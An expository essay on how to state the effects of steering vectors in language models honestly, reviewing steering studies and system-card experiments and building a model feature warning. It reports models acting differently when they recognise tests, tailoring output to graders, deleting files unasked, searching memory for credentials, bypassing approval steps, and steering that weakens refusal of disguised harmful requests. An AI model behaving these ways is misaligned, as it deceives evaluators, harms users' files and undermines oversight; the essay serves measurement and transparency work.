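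A feature warning based on this study could include the finding that turning up "gender bias awareness" in Claude 3 Sonnet increased measured gender and age bias on a multiple-choice test. The researchers measured bias only with multiple-choice questions, so the warning could not include an estimate of how biased the model would be in conversation. They also sampled ten answers per question, which left enough noise to hide small effects.

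### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants less flattery can also just ask for it in a system prompt. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts taken from the labels of autoencoder features, using Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions and tried to make it work the concept into its answers, testing each steering method at 14 strengths.

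Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. One that is full of the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores 0. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to measure the result.

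| Method | Average score, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| A prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| The best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained on examples | 0.543 |
| A vector from the difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| An autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Points are whole numbers, so the lowest score above zero is 1. If the researchers scored each answer separately, as their description implies, an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six answers steered with an autoencoder feature passed on all three counts. For the difference vectors, it was at most about one in four. These results use the best strength for each concept, so a developer using one fixed strength would not match them.

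Increasing the steering strength always made the model follow instructions less well. As strength increased, the concept score rose and then fell in earlier layers but mostly kept rising in later ones.

The table has two limitations as a measure of steering in general. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, which probably lowered the autoencoder features' scores somewhat. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, point out that the test requires the concept even where it is irrelevant to the question, which few developers want. A vector that fails to make a model mention bridges in a recipe might still make it more cautious.

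AxBench is mainly a reason to keep warnings modest. A developer could tell users that turning up a given feature in Gemma-2 sometimes produced the labelled concept, but it would be a frightening exaggeration to say that whoever controls the feature controls the answer.

#### What a commercial tool did to accuracy

Auto Steer, which chose the features to change in Goodfire's trial tool, is closer to what a paying customer might use. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 14 requests, including "humorous", "concise" and "persuasive". They gave two Llama models 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, and asked the models to reason in writing before choosing an answer. A language model scored the reasoning out of 5 for coherence and for how well it matched the request.

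| | No request | Request in the prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B:** behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| **Llama 70B:** behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than a plain request did, but the models got many more questions wrong. The loss of accuracy varied widely between requests. The smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% when steered to be concise, 32.2% when steered to be humorous, and 24.7% when steered to be educational and accessible, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Some of these failures were answers that never reached a choice, which the researchers counted as wrong.

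The same requests did no such damage when the researchers put them in the prompt, so the steering itself probably made the chemistry answers worse, not the attempt to be funny. But Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength, and a lower one might have done less harm. The easiest way to reconcile their result with Anthropic's sweet spot is that Auto Steer changes several features at once, at a strength that may be outside the safe range for these models.

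A business offering the smaller Llama model with this setting could reasonably warn customers that steering the model to be humorous cut its score on exam questions to about half the unsteered average. The warning would be useful because a customer who chose a funny tutor for her son would not expect it to get worse at algebra. The figure does not show how other tools would perform, or how this one would perform at a weaker setting.

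### Effects on other behaviours

Exam scores can stay the same while other behaviour changes. In *SteeringSafety* (first called SteeringControl), Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models towards one goal at a time and then checked their other behaviour. The goals were to reduce bias, reduce false statements and, as a safety test, make the models more willing to give harmful answers. The checks covered 17 datasets, including tests of sycophancy, political views, moral judgment and reasoning.

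To summarize the side effects, the researchers squared the change on each dataset outside the goal, averaged the squares and took the square root. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, the plain average is a change of −1, which looks harmless, but this measure gives about 7.

Side effects on reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. They were largest for moral and political judgments and for social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation. For these, they exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and were around 5% in the other two models. The largest single decline was 76%. A developer who ran only reasoning tests would have missed nearly all of these side effects.

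The direction of a side effect also depended on the model. Steering Gemma-2-2B to stop contradicting the documents it was given moved its political answers to the left, while steering Llama-3.1-8B for the same purpose moved its answers to the right.

Developers can reduce the side effects of steering. Siu and colleagues normally screened out vectors that changed the models' predictions too much on ordinary prompts, and without this step the side effects often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target. This usually preserved the intended effect with fewer side effects than unscreened steering, but it worked badly for bias, and some side effects remained.

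When a safeguard applies only to flagged requests, as Fable 5's first one did, a developer should measure its side effects on those requests, because an average over all users would make the side effects look tiny.

This research would support a warning such as "In Llama-3.1-8B, steering to reduce contradictions also moved political answers to the right," but the same claim would be false for Gemma.

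#### Checks that come out well and still miss something

Goyal and Daumé studied a change that most users would welcome. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some innocent ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The researchers used five steering methods to reduce these mistaken refusals in four models, and checked three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity: does the model still write fluently and do as well on unrelated tests?
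- Control specificity: does it still refuse requests that are plainly harmful?
- Robust specificity: does it still refuse when someone has disguised a harmful request to get past its safeguards?

Before steering, the models complied with 63% to 84% of the innocent requests. A simple difference vector raised this by 8 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Exam scores held steady with one clear exception, a trained vector that cut Qwen-7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. The refusal rate for plainly harmful requests also mostly held steady, falling by at most 10 points.

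In the robustness check, steering consistently made the models more likely to comply with disguised harmful requests, even when the researchers had built the vectors to preserve proper refusals. The likely reason is that a good disguise makes the model's activations resemble those for innocent requests, so steering towards compliance affects both. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, likewise found that steering can make a model much easier or much harder to manipulate into unsafe answers, depending on the behaviour the vector targets.

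A developer that stopped after the first two checks could have accurately announced that steering reduced needless refusals without lowering test scores or weakening ordinary safety, and readers would have concluded that the change was safe. After all three checks, the developer could say that steering made the model more helpful but also easier to misuse. Anyone who says that steering has no side effects knows only that certain tests showed none, and should name those tests.

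A good score on the target behavior can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to reduce social bias in models before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to stereotypes, and an overall score did not show the difference. The models people chat with are fine-tuned, so the claim that steering reduces bias would need evidence that stereotyped answers became rarer.

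### Changes in the writing

Steering also affects how an answer reads. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (*When Steering Shifts Discourse*, 2026) steered three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on 11 sets of questions on topics such as wealth-seeking and conscientiousness. Another language model compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question on 15 qualities, including formality, ambiguity and use of evidence. The researchers started with 26 qualities and dropped those on which that model did not agree well enough with a human reader.

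Of the 495 comparisons (three models, 11 question sets and 15 qualities), 424 (86%) showed a statistically significant change. Significance alone means little here, because most of the question sets have about a thousand questions, enough to detect changes that no reader would notice. It is more informative to look at which changes were consistently in the same direction.

Ambiguity increased significantly in 94% of comparisons, contradiction in 91% and the use of metaphor in 76%. The changes in ambiguity and contradiction were also large, as measured by how consistently pairs of answers moved in one direction, though neither quality was very common overall. Formality changed much less consistently, falling in 46% of comparisons and rising in 30%. The use of evidence to support claims fell in 49% and rose in 33%. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen and shallower in Llama and Gemma.

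Most earlier researchers measured text quality with perplexity, roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity correlated poorly with the changes steering caused, at most 0.38 for any quality. A steered answer can therefore read smoothly and still contradict itself.

Adarsh and colleagues also tried to undo the side effects by adding a second vector for the affected quality. This restored the original level in 78% of cases and kept the intended behaviour in about 93%. Of the 484 successfully corrected answers they read, 74% were clean and 16% contained repetition. So a developer can repair some of the side effects, but the repair has side effects of its own.

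The finding about ambiguity and contradiction comes closest to supporting a general statement about steering with vectors from contrasting prompts. A developer using that method could say that steered answers tend to be vaguer and to contradict themselves more often, but shouldn't say that they are less formal, because that would be wrong too often.

### Variation between prompts and models

An average score can differ from almost all of the individual scores. In the Auto Steer test, behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5. For most combinations of request and question, steering either worked completely or did nothing, so an average of 3.3 describes a half-funny answer that the model seldom wrote.

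An average effect can also understate how many conversations steering changes. Suppose an unsteered model flatters the user in 20 of 100 conversations and a steered one does so in 40. Steering might have added flattery to 20 conversations and left the rest unchanged, or added it to 35 and removed it from 15. The average effect is 20 percentage points either way, but steering changed 20 conversations in the first case and 50 in the second. Someone with access to both versions can count the changes by comparing their answers to each prompt, but a user with a single answer can't make that comparison or tell from the published average whether steering affects the answer to her prompt.

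The effects of steering also differ between models. At the same default setting, Auto Steer reduced the larger Llama's accuracy less than the smaller one's. Adarsh and colleagues had to use a separate range of strengths for each model, up to 2 for Llama, 3 for Gemma and 4 for Qwen, so "steered at strength 2" means something different in each.

Some patterns carry over from one model to another. When Siu and colleagues repeated their tests on smaller Qwen models, much the same methods worked best and social behaviours were again the most sensitive. That is a reason to test a new model for the same kinds of side effect, but not to assume the same figures. Most of the newer studies used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so it would be rash to apply their figures to a model like Fable 5.

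### When a different strength does something different

Changing the strength of steering can change which task a model performs, although a dose-response curve suggests that more steering only strengthens the same effect until the answers become incoherent. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steers a model to four different tasks at four different strengths. One of the tasks is to write with a negative tone. In a second experiment, he found two vectors that each steer to a different task, but whose sum steers to a third, unrelated task.

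This is possible because the later layers don't necessarily respond to a change in proportion to its size. A small push and a large push in the same direction can have quite different effects.

Hewitt used optimisation to search for vectors with this behaviour. A critic could object that they are unnatural, and that vectors from autoencoders or contrasting prompts are better behaved. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural, and that averages of activations are odd objects too. The objection still has some force, because the experiments show that such vectors exist but not that a developer is likely to run into one. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave in the simple way.

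Even so, the result means that developers can't be sure how a vector behaves at strengths they haven't tested. If a vector produces a little flattery at strength 2 and a lot at strength 6, a moderate amount at 4 is usually a sensible guess, but only a test can confirm it. The nurse prompt shows a milder version of the problem in an ordinary feature, where the answer changed from nurses to schoolteachers as the strength went up.

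A warning can therefore cover only the strengths that someone tested, and it should name them. It also covers only one feature at a time, while tools like Auto Steer change several at once. If a developer has published one warning about a feature for caution and another about a feature for brevity, users still don't know what happens when the developer turns up both.

### When a model's words change and its actions don't

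Many tests of steering ask the model about itself or its opinions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that calls itself bold after steering also acts boldly, using four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The researchers measured what the models reported with two psychological questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player keeps turning over cards for a reward until a bad card costs money. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. They used the same steering vectors at the same strengths in the questionnaires and the games.

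Adding any large enough vector disturbs a model, so the researchers also tested random vectors of the same size. They counted an effect as real only if it differed from the random vectors' effects by more than 3.5 times the standard deviation of those effects. This test is stricter than comparing the steered model with the unsteered one because it rules out changes that any disturbance would cause.

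Five of the methods built vectors from descriptions of personality, such as that of a person who seeks thrills. Each was tested on four models, using two questionnaires and two games. The questionnaire answers moved by more than the threshold in 31 of the 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. Behaviour in the games didn't pass the threshold in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. The models described themselves as risk-takers but played as before, even when the steering was stronger.

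By contrast, vectors built from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but barely changed questionnaire results. Their typical effect on behaviour was 42 times the spread of the random vectors' effects. However, a vector made from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

Vectors built from instructions such as "take maximum risks" seemed to change both. When the researchers removed the part of those vectors that reflected surface cues, mostly words about quantity, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. The original vectors had apparently pushed the models towards larger numbers more than towards risk.

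Kocielnik and colleagues shifted models' behaviour and questionnaire answers together in 91% of cases by adding one vector for each. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, the models reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A developer could therefore, in principle, steer a model to describe itself as cautious while taking risks.

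The study covers one trait and two simple games, and other traits may behave differently. Its trait-based results would still justify a warning such as "Turning up this feature makes the model describe itself as more willing to take risks." But people who let a model trade shares or run programs for them would want to know whether it will actually take more risks with their money or files. The developer would have to test the model on that kind of work to tell them.

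## How to state a steering effect honestly

Suppose a developer tests a steering vector meant to make a model praise people's work. The developer collects 200 short stories that editors have judged weak, asks the model for its opinion of each, and counts how often it calls the story excellent. The model does so 4 times without steering and 26 times with it. The developer could accurately summarize this test as "Steering makes our model 6.5 times as likely to overpraise" or as "Even when we steer it, our model avoids overpraise 87% of the time." These two summaries would give readers very different ideas of what steering does.

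### What a warning must contain

| What to state | What readers may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The result applies to every model with the same brand name |
| Steering strength | Any amount of steering has this effect |
| Baseline rate | The unsteered model never behaves this way |
| Steered rate | The steered model nearly always does |
| Absolute difference, with its interval | The test measured the effect exactly |
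| Number and kind of prompts | The effect is the same for every request |
| Known off-target effects, and the tests that looked for them | Nothing else changed |
| Who can apply the steering | Only the developer can, or anyone can |
| Whether the product uses it | The answer on the screen was steered, or can't have been |

The model version is easy to overlook. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. A figure from an early version may therefore be wrong for the version that customers use. Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after it released Fable 5, so a warning that says only "Claude Fable" would now seem to cover both.

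### From counts to an interval

The baseline rate in the example is 4 out of 200, or 2%, and the steered rate is 26 out of 200, or 13%. The difference is 11 percentage points. Another 200 stories would have given slightly different counts, and a 95% interval shows roughly how much the difference could vary for that reason. The usual formula is

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

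where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of answers in each group. With 0.02, 0.13 and 200, the square root comes to 0.026, so the interval is 11 ± 5 points, or about 6 to 16. If the developer repeated the test many times with new stories, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true difference.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Because the developer used the same stories twice, the developer can estimate the effect a little more precisely by counting the stories on which the two answers differ. If steering added overpraise to 22 answers and removed it from none, the interval narrows to about 7 to 15.

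The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for a careless judge or for test stories that differ from those users write. It's also too narrow if the developer gets its 200 answers by asking about 20 stories ten times each, because answers about the same story tend to be similar.

### Why the ratio alone misleads

Dividing 13% by 2% gives 6.5, but so do many other pairs of rates:

| Baseline rate | Steered rate | Ratio | Extra cases in 10,000 answers |
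|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.13% | 6.5 | 11 |
| 2% | 13% | 6.5 | 1,100 |
| 12% | 78% | 6.5 | 6,600 |

Someone who reads only "6.5 times" can't tell which row applies. The ratio is also much less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on the 4 unsteered cases. With 2 unsteered cases the ratio would be 13, and with 6 it would be 4.3, while the difference would only change from 11 points to 12 or 10. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 2.3 to 18.

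A developer can also make the same result look alarming or mild by choosing which outcome to report as a ratio. The share of answers with overpraise rose 6.5-fold, from 2% to 13%, while the share without it fell from 98% to 87%, a relative fall of only 11%. The absolute difference is 11 points either way.

In October 1995, British drug regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. The absolute risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and one common estimate is 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people understand risk, uses the case to argue that health warnings should give absolute figures. Experiments support him, since patients and doctors tend to think a treatment works better when they see only the relative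 figure. None of this research concerns steering, but steering can also double how often a behavior occurs while leaving it rare.

An absolute difference can also mislead when the behaviour is rare and serious. Suppose steering raises the rate of dangerous medical advice from 0.02% to 0.13%. The rise is only 0.11 points, but it means 11,000 more dangerous answers in every ten million. Publishing both rates is safest, because readers can then work out the difference and the ratio.

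### When a test finds nothing

The developer also checks whether steering makes the model insult the writers, and finds no insults in 300 answers. The true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 insults in a million answers, so the developer can't conclude that steering doesn't cause insults. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no insults in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers with no insults.

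The rule of three is useful for reading system cards. Anthropic searched 465 internal sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool, for signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test, and found no stated suspicion in about 2,700 turns. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. Turns from one session aren't independent, though, so a cautious reader might count each session as a single trial, which raises the limit to about 0.6%. Readers can make this calculation because Anthropic published the counts instead of only reporting that it saw no cases.

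### Reporting only the strongest feature

A developer with a large autoencoder can test hundreds of features and write about the most dramatic one. Suppose it tests 100 features that have no effect on overpraise, using 200 stories for each, and the true rate is always 2%. Each test should yield about 4 cases of overpraise, but the probability that at least one yields 9 or more by chance is about 87%. The developer could then announce a feature that "more than doubles" overpraise and cite real counts, even though the feature has no effect on it.

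Selection also exaggerates real effects, because the top feature's score usually reflects both a large effect and some luck. Developers can correct for this by picking the feature with one set of prompts, measuring its effect again with another, and publishing the second result. Wu and colleagues took the same precaution when choosing steering strengths. A warning should also state how many features, strengths, prompts and scoring methods the developer tried, since a developer who tries enough combinations will find one with a striking effect.

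### "Can cause" and "causes"

The invented test shows that steering at this strength can make the model overpraise weak stories. It doesn't show that steering causes overpraise in normal use, because that also depends on how often the developer steers and what people ask. Suppose 5% of requests are for an opinion on weak writing. If the developer steers all of them, steering spoils 0.05 × 11% = 0.55% of all answers, or about 1 in 180. If the developer steers only one in a hundred of those requests, the figure falls to 55 in a million. If the developer never steers outside the laboratory, the figure is zero, though it is still true that steering can cause overpraise.

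"Can" is vague by itself, because it is accurate whether the effect appears in one answer in a million or in all of them. The two rates and the description of the prompts make it specific. A claim about normal use needs evidence from normal use, or at least an estimate like the one above, with its assumptions stated. Anthropic made such a claim when it predicted that Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have little other effect on the model's behaviour, but it published no rates to support the prediction.

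### Steering against awareness of tests

Anthropic's system cards contain some of the most detailed public accounts of steering in commercial models. They are research reports rather than feature warnings, so it is acceptable for them to omit some of the items on the list. But journalists and customers also read them, and sentences from them get quoted out of context.

In several of the experiments, Anthropic examined whether a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test. It built vectors from pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other a similar situation without a test. It then steered the model away from the test direction and looked for worse behaviour in an automated audit, in which another model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and rates what it does. Like Kocielnik and colleagues, Anthropic compared the results with those of control vectors, which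 it made from irrelevant pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. It measured steering strength on a scale where 1 is the length of an average activation in the model's middle layer.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the card | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Vectors related to testing | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Control vectors | "Several" | "Several" | 5 |
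| Strength | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Number of audit scenarios | Not in the passage | Not in the passage | 200 |
| Baseline and steered results | In charts | In charts | In charts |
| Intervals | 95%, in charts | 95%, in charts | 95%, in charts |

#### Opus 4.6

One of the four vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6, and the rest had much smaller effects. Anthropic compares the result with other models instead of giving figures. Steered Opus 4.6 behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but better than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. This ranks the steered model but doesn't show how much steering changed its behaviour.

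The largest increases in "misaligned behaviour" were in helping users with misuse and obeying harmful system prompts, but a lay reader could easily take the phrase to mean blackmail or sabotage. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes, the rates stayed near zero with every vector. Scores for sycophancy and for helping to deceive a user also stayed near zero. Some readers might take "near zero" to mean "never", and we can't use the rule of three to correct that impression because the passage doesn't give the number of trials.

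The results also don't show how Opus 4.6 behaves when it is completely unaware that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the model's activations during the blackmail test and found that steering had greatly reduced the signs that the model was aware of the test without saying so, but these signs were still fairly common.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. The model may help with misuse more often in real conditions than in tests. Or reasoning about whether it is being tested may be one of the ways it detects misuse, in which case it would do this with real users too. Only the first explanation would justify a warning about normal use.

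#### Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview on scenarios slightly different from those in its main audit. It first reports that all three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, but later refers to weaker effects from "the other evaluation awareness vectors" without saying which vector it is setting apart, so readers have to check the charts to find out.

The average score for deceiving users rose slightly with steering, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10, and Anthropic attributes the rise to small changes in the ratings. "Steering made the model more deceptive" would be an acceptable headline by normal standards, but most people would picture a model that had started to lie. Because an average doesn't show how many conversations contained a lie, a warning should give the share of answers that scored above a stated threshold.

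#### Mythos 5

Anthropic steered Mythos 5 at a tenth of the earlier strength. One of the three vectors, made from descriptions of an AI that behaves differently when observed, clearly reduced the model's remarks about tests and increased misaligned behaviour. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

Anthropic reports that the control vectors had effects on misaligned behaviour "of comparable or smaller magnitude" than the successful vector, so part of the increase may come from disturbing the model at all, whatever the vector represents. In the chart caption, Anthropic describes the controls' effects as smaller and less consistent, so someone who read only the caption would be more confident than the text justifies. The evidence is stronger for the drop in remarks about tests, because the controls did not consistently increase or decrease those remarks.

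The list therefore needs a tenth item, the effect of control vectors of the same size. In the invented example, suppose that a vector about trains had produced overpraise in 20 of 200 answers. Then only 6 of the 26 cases, or 3 of the 11 percentage points, could be attributed to the praise vector in particular.

Selection may also have enlarged the effect in Mythos 5. Anthropic weighted its 200 scenarios toward those in which the model tends to mention tests. This suits a study of awareness but not an estimate of the average effect across all scenarios. The largest increases were in accepting claims of permission the model couldn't check and in bypassing an approval step. Anthropic says it newly highlighted these two behaviours for this analysis, but doesn't say whether it picked them before seeing the results.

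Anthropic also warns that its vectors may change more than the model's awareness of being tested. It cites outside researchers who found that the vector contrasting testing with conversation may make a model friendlier and chattier, and it reports similar results from its own experiments. The one vector that had a clear effect on Opus 4.6 came from the same pair of sentences, so friendliness may have caused some of that model's extra willingness to help with misuse. A warning worded "when the model forgets about tests, it helps with misuse" would have treated the vector's name as the explanation for its effect.

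### Steering against awareness of grading

Another experiment in the same card concerned automatic graders. During training, a model often writes code that a second model scores, and it may learn to tailor its output to the grader. Anthropic steered a somewhat different version of Mythos 5 away from awareness of grading, on a random sample of the coding tasks where this problem was most likely. Steering made the model less likely, when writing to users, to present minor decisions as judgment calls, to draw attention to its own good conduct, and to declare that it had followed instructions. It also lowered the model's scores from the graders.

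Anthropic concludes that steering mainly changed the presentation of the solutions and left their content alone, but adds that it "did not quantify other effects". A programmer who saw only the conclusion would assume that somebody had tested the code and found it as good as before. The lower scores don't prove that the code got worse, because the graders appear to reward the same habits that steering reduced. An honest warning would read, "Steering reduced three habits of presentation. We did not measure its effect on the quality of the code."

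### Emotion vectors

An emotion vector is a steering vector built from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. Anthropic used such vectors to study destructive actions by an earlier version of Mythos Preview, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. Researchers took real sessions containing these actions, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue while they steered it with or against various vectors.

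Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common and reduced how much the model thought before acting. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects, as did personality vectors such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risk. It also found that, without steering, positive emotion vectors tended to be more active just before destructive actions, which makes it less likely that the steering result is merely a side effect of changing the model's activations.

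"A relaxed Claude deletes your files" would still be a bad summary, for three reasons. The test used only sessions in which the model had already done damage, so the rates would be far too high for ordinary programming. The main chart shows the difference between steering towards an emotion and steering away from it, and someone who took this for the change from normal behaviour would probably overestimate the effect. Anthropic also tested "a large panel" of candidates before reporting the three groups that had reliable effects. In the passage, Anthropic doesn't say how many it tried or whether it repeated the test on new sessions.

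#### What the names of the vectors suggest

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that these vectors may not represent emotions at all. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a vector from stories about desperation may partly capture the situation of having few options left. Steering with the vectors for paranoia, an emotional state, and perfectionism, a personality trait, made the model more careful in both cases. Peiris thinks this is easier to explain if both suggest a situation that calls for care.

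She also points to an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used 171 emotion vectors. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat on tasks more often, but its writing didn't sound desperate. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but the model's writing then included words in capitals and broken-off sentences.

Peiris reinterprets published results without running a new experiment, and a defender of the emotional reading could reply that different emotions lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. She proposes checking whether emotion vectors are active when the model conceals something it has done, which could help decide between the two accounts. A warning can be accurate before this is settled if it describes what the researchers did: "Adding a vector made from stories about relaxed characters increased destructive actions in these sessions." But anyone who wants to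 predict what the vector will do elsewhere, or to make a model safer by keeping it calm, needs to know which account is right.

The same card has a clearer example of a feature whose name suggests the wrong effect. In one session, Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials. When Anthropic turned up a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but this time the model never considered searching and did the task normally. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer.

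The 95% intervals in the chart of the password experiment cover repeated continuations of one session, so they show how reliably the feature affects that session, but not whether it would affect others. The intervals for the emotion vectors cover variation across scenarios, so they are more useful for judging new cases. Few readers would think to ask what varied, because both charts use the same kind of bars or shading labelled "95%".

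### One finding at three lengths

The overpraise example can now become a full warning, with a few more invented details. The developer's business customers can use the steering in their own products, but the developer doesn't use it in its own app. A line in that app might read:

> Steering can make this model overpraise weak writing. In our test, it did so in 13 in 100 answers with steering, compared with 2 in 100 without it. We don't use this steering in this app.

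A paragraph on a help page has room for the uncertainty and the side effects:

> We can steer Model X 2.1 to give more praise. In a test on 200 weak short stories, the steered model called 13% of them excellent, compared with 2% without steering. The true increase is probably between 6 and 16 percentage points. We tested only one steering strength, and others may have different effects. Steering may also have lowered exam scores slightly, but our test was too small to be sure. Business customers with access to steering can use it in their own products. We do not use it in our app.

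The system-card entry is for people who want to check the claim. Some outsiders already examine system cards. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable that card is, and compares it with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X 2.1, the released version |
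| Steering | Vector from 300 pairs of flattering and candid reviews, added at one layer at 0.08 of the average activation length |
| Behaviour counted | The model calls a story excellent after two editors rated it weak. A person checked every answer |
| Prompts | 200 stories in English, with one steered and one unsteered answer each |
| Baseline rate | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Steered rate | 26 of 200 (13%) |
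| Difference | 11 points (95% interval 6 to 16) |
| Control vectors | Five unrelated vectors of the same size gave between 3 and 7 cases in 200 |
| Selection | The strongest of 40 vectors in a first test. These figures come from a second test with new stories |
| Off-target effects | Exam questions: 405 of 500 correct without steering and 390 with it, a fall of 3 points (95% interval from a fall of 8 to a rise of 2). Insults: none in 300 answers, so the rate could be up to about 1% |
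| Not tested | Other languages, long conversations, other strengths |
| Who can apply it | Our staff, and business customers with access to steering |
| Use in the product | Not used in our app. Business customers may use it in theirs |

"Our test was too small to be sure" is a plainer and more accurate summary of the exam result than "no significant effect on accuracy". Many developers would choose the second wording because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a fall of 8 points, which a student would notice.

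The line in the app leaves out the interval, the strength and the controls, but it keeps both rates and the fact that the app doesn't use the steering. If space were tighter, the developer should cut the figures before the sentence about the app, because users need that sentence to know whether the steering can affect them in the app. That sentence is also the most likely to go out of date. It becomes false once the developer starts using the vector in the app, while the test result stays true for version 2.1. For the same reason, a business customer that uses the vector in its own product can't copy the line into that product.

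## Deciding when a warning is warranted

Even an accurate warning takes up readers' attention, so the developer in the overpraise example has to decide whether to publish a feature warning about the praise vector and whether to attach a per-response notice to a particular answer. The developer's software has to make the second decision before the user sees the answer. One can be warranted without the other. A developer that offers a vector to business customers but never uses it has something to warn about but no steered answers of its own to label. A developer that steers a few answers as a safeguard may need to give those users a notice even if the vector's effect is too small for a published warning.

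### Whether a feature deserves a published warning

Whether a warning is warranted depends mostly on how much steering changes the model's behaviour, how much harm the change does, who can steer, and whether readers who knew about it could do anything. A writer who learns that a tool overpraises weak stories can ask a friend to read hers, but she can do little with a warning that steering makes answers slightly vaguer.

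To weigh these factors together, let p be the probability that steering changes an answer in a way that matters to the reader. Let C be the cost of warning a reader who didn't need it, and L the loss to a reader who needed a warning and didn't get one. If the developer warns, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the developer stays silent, it is pL. Warning is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (C + L).

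If a missing warning is 19 times as bad as a needless one, then C = 1 and L = 19, and the developer should warn when p is above 1/20, or 5%.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning to decide when a test result justifies treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This is a threshold of 10%, which means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* gives a ratio of about 19 for a 5% threshold.

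Effect size and access to steering affect p, while severity and the reader's ability to act affect L. Vickers and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a drug that has a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth taking only if the patient's heart attack risk is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Likewise, a warning is worth giving at a lower probability if it helps readers avoid more of the harm. If it doesn't help them avoid any, it is never worth giving on these grounds.

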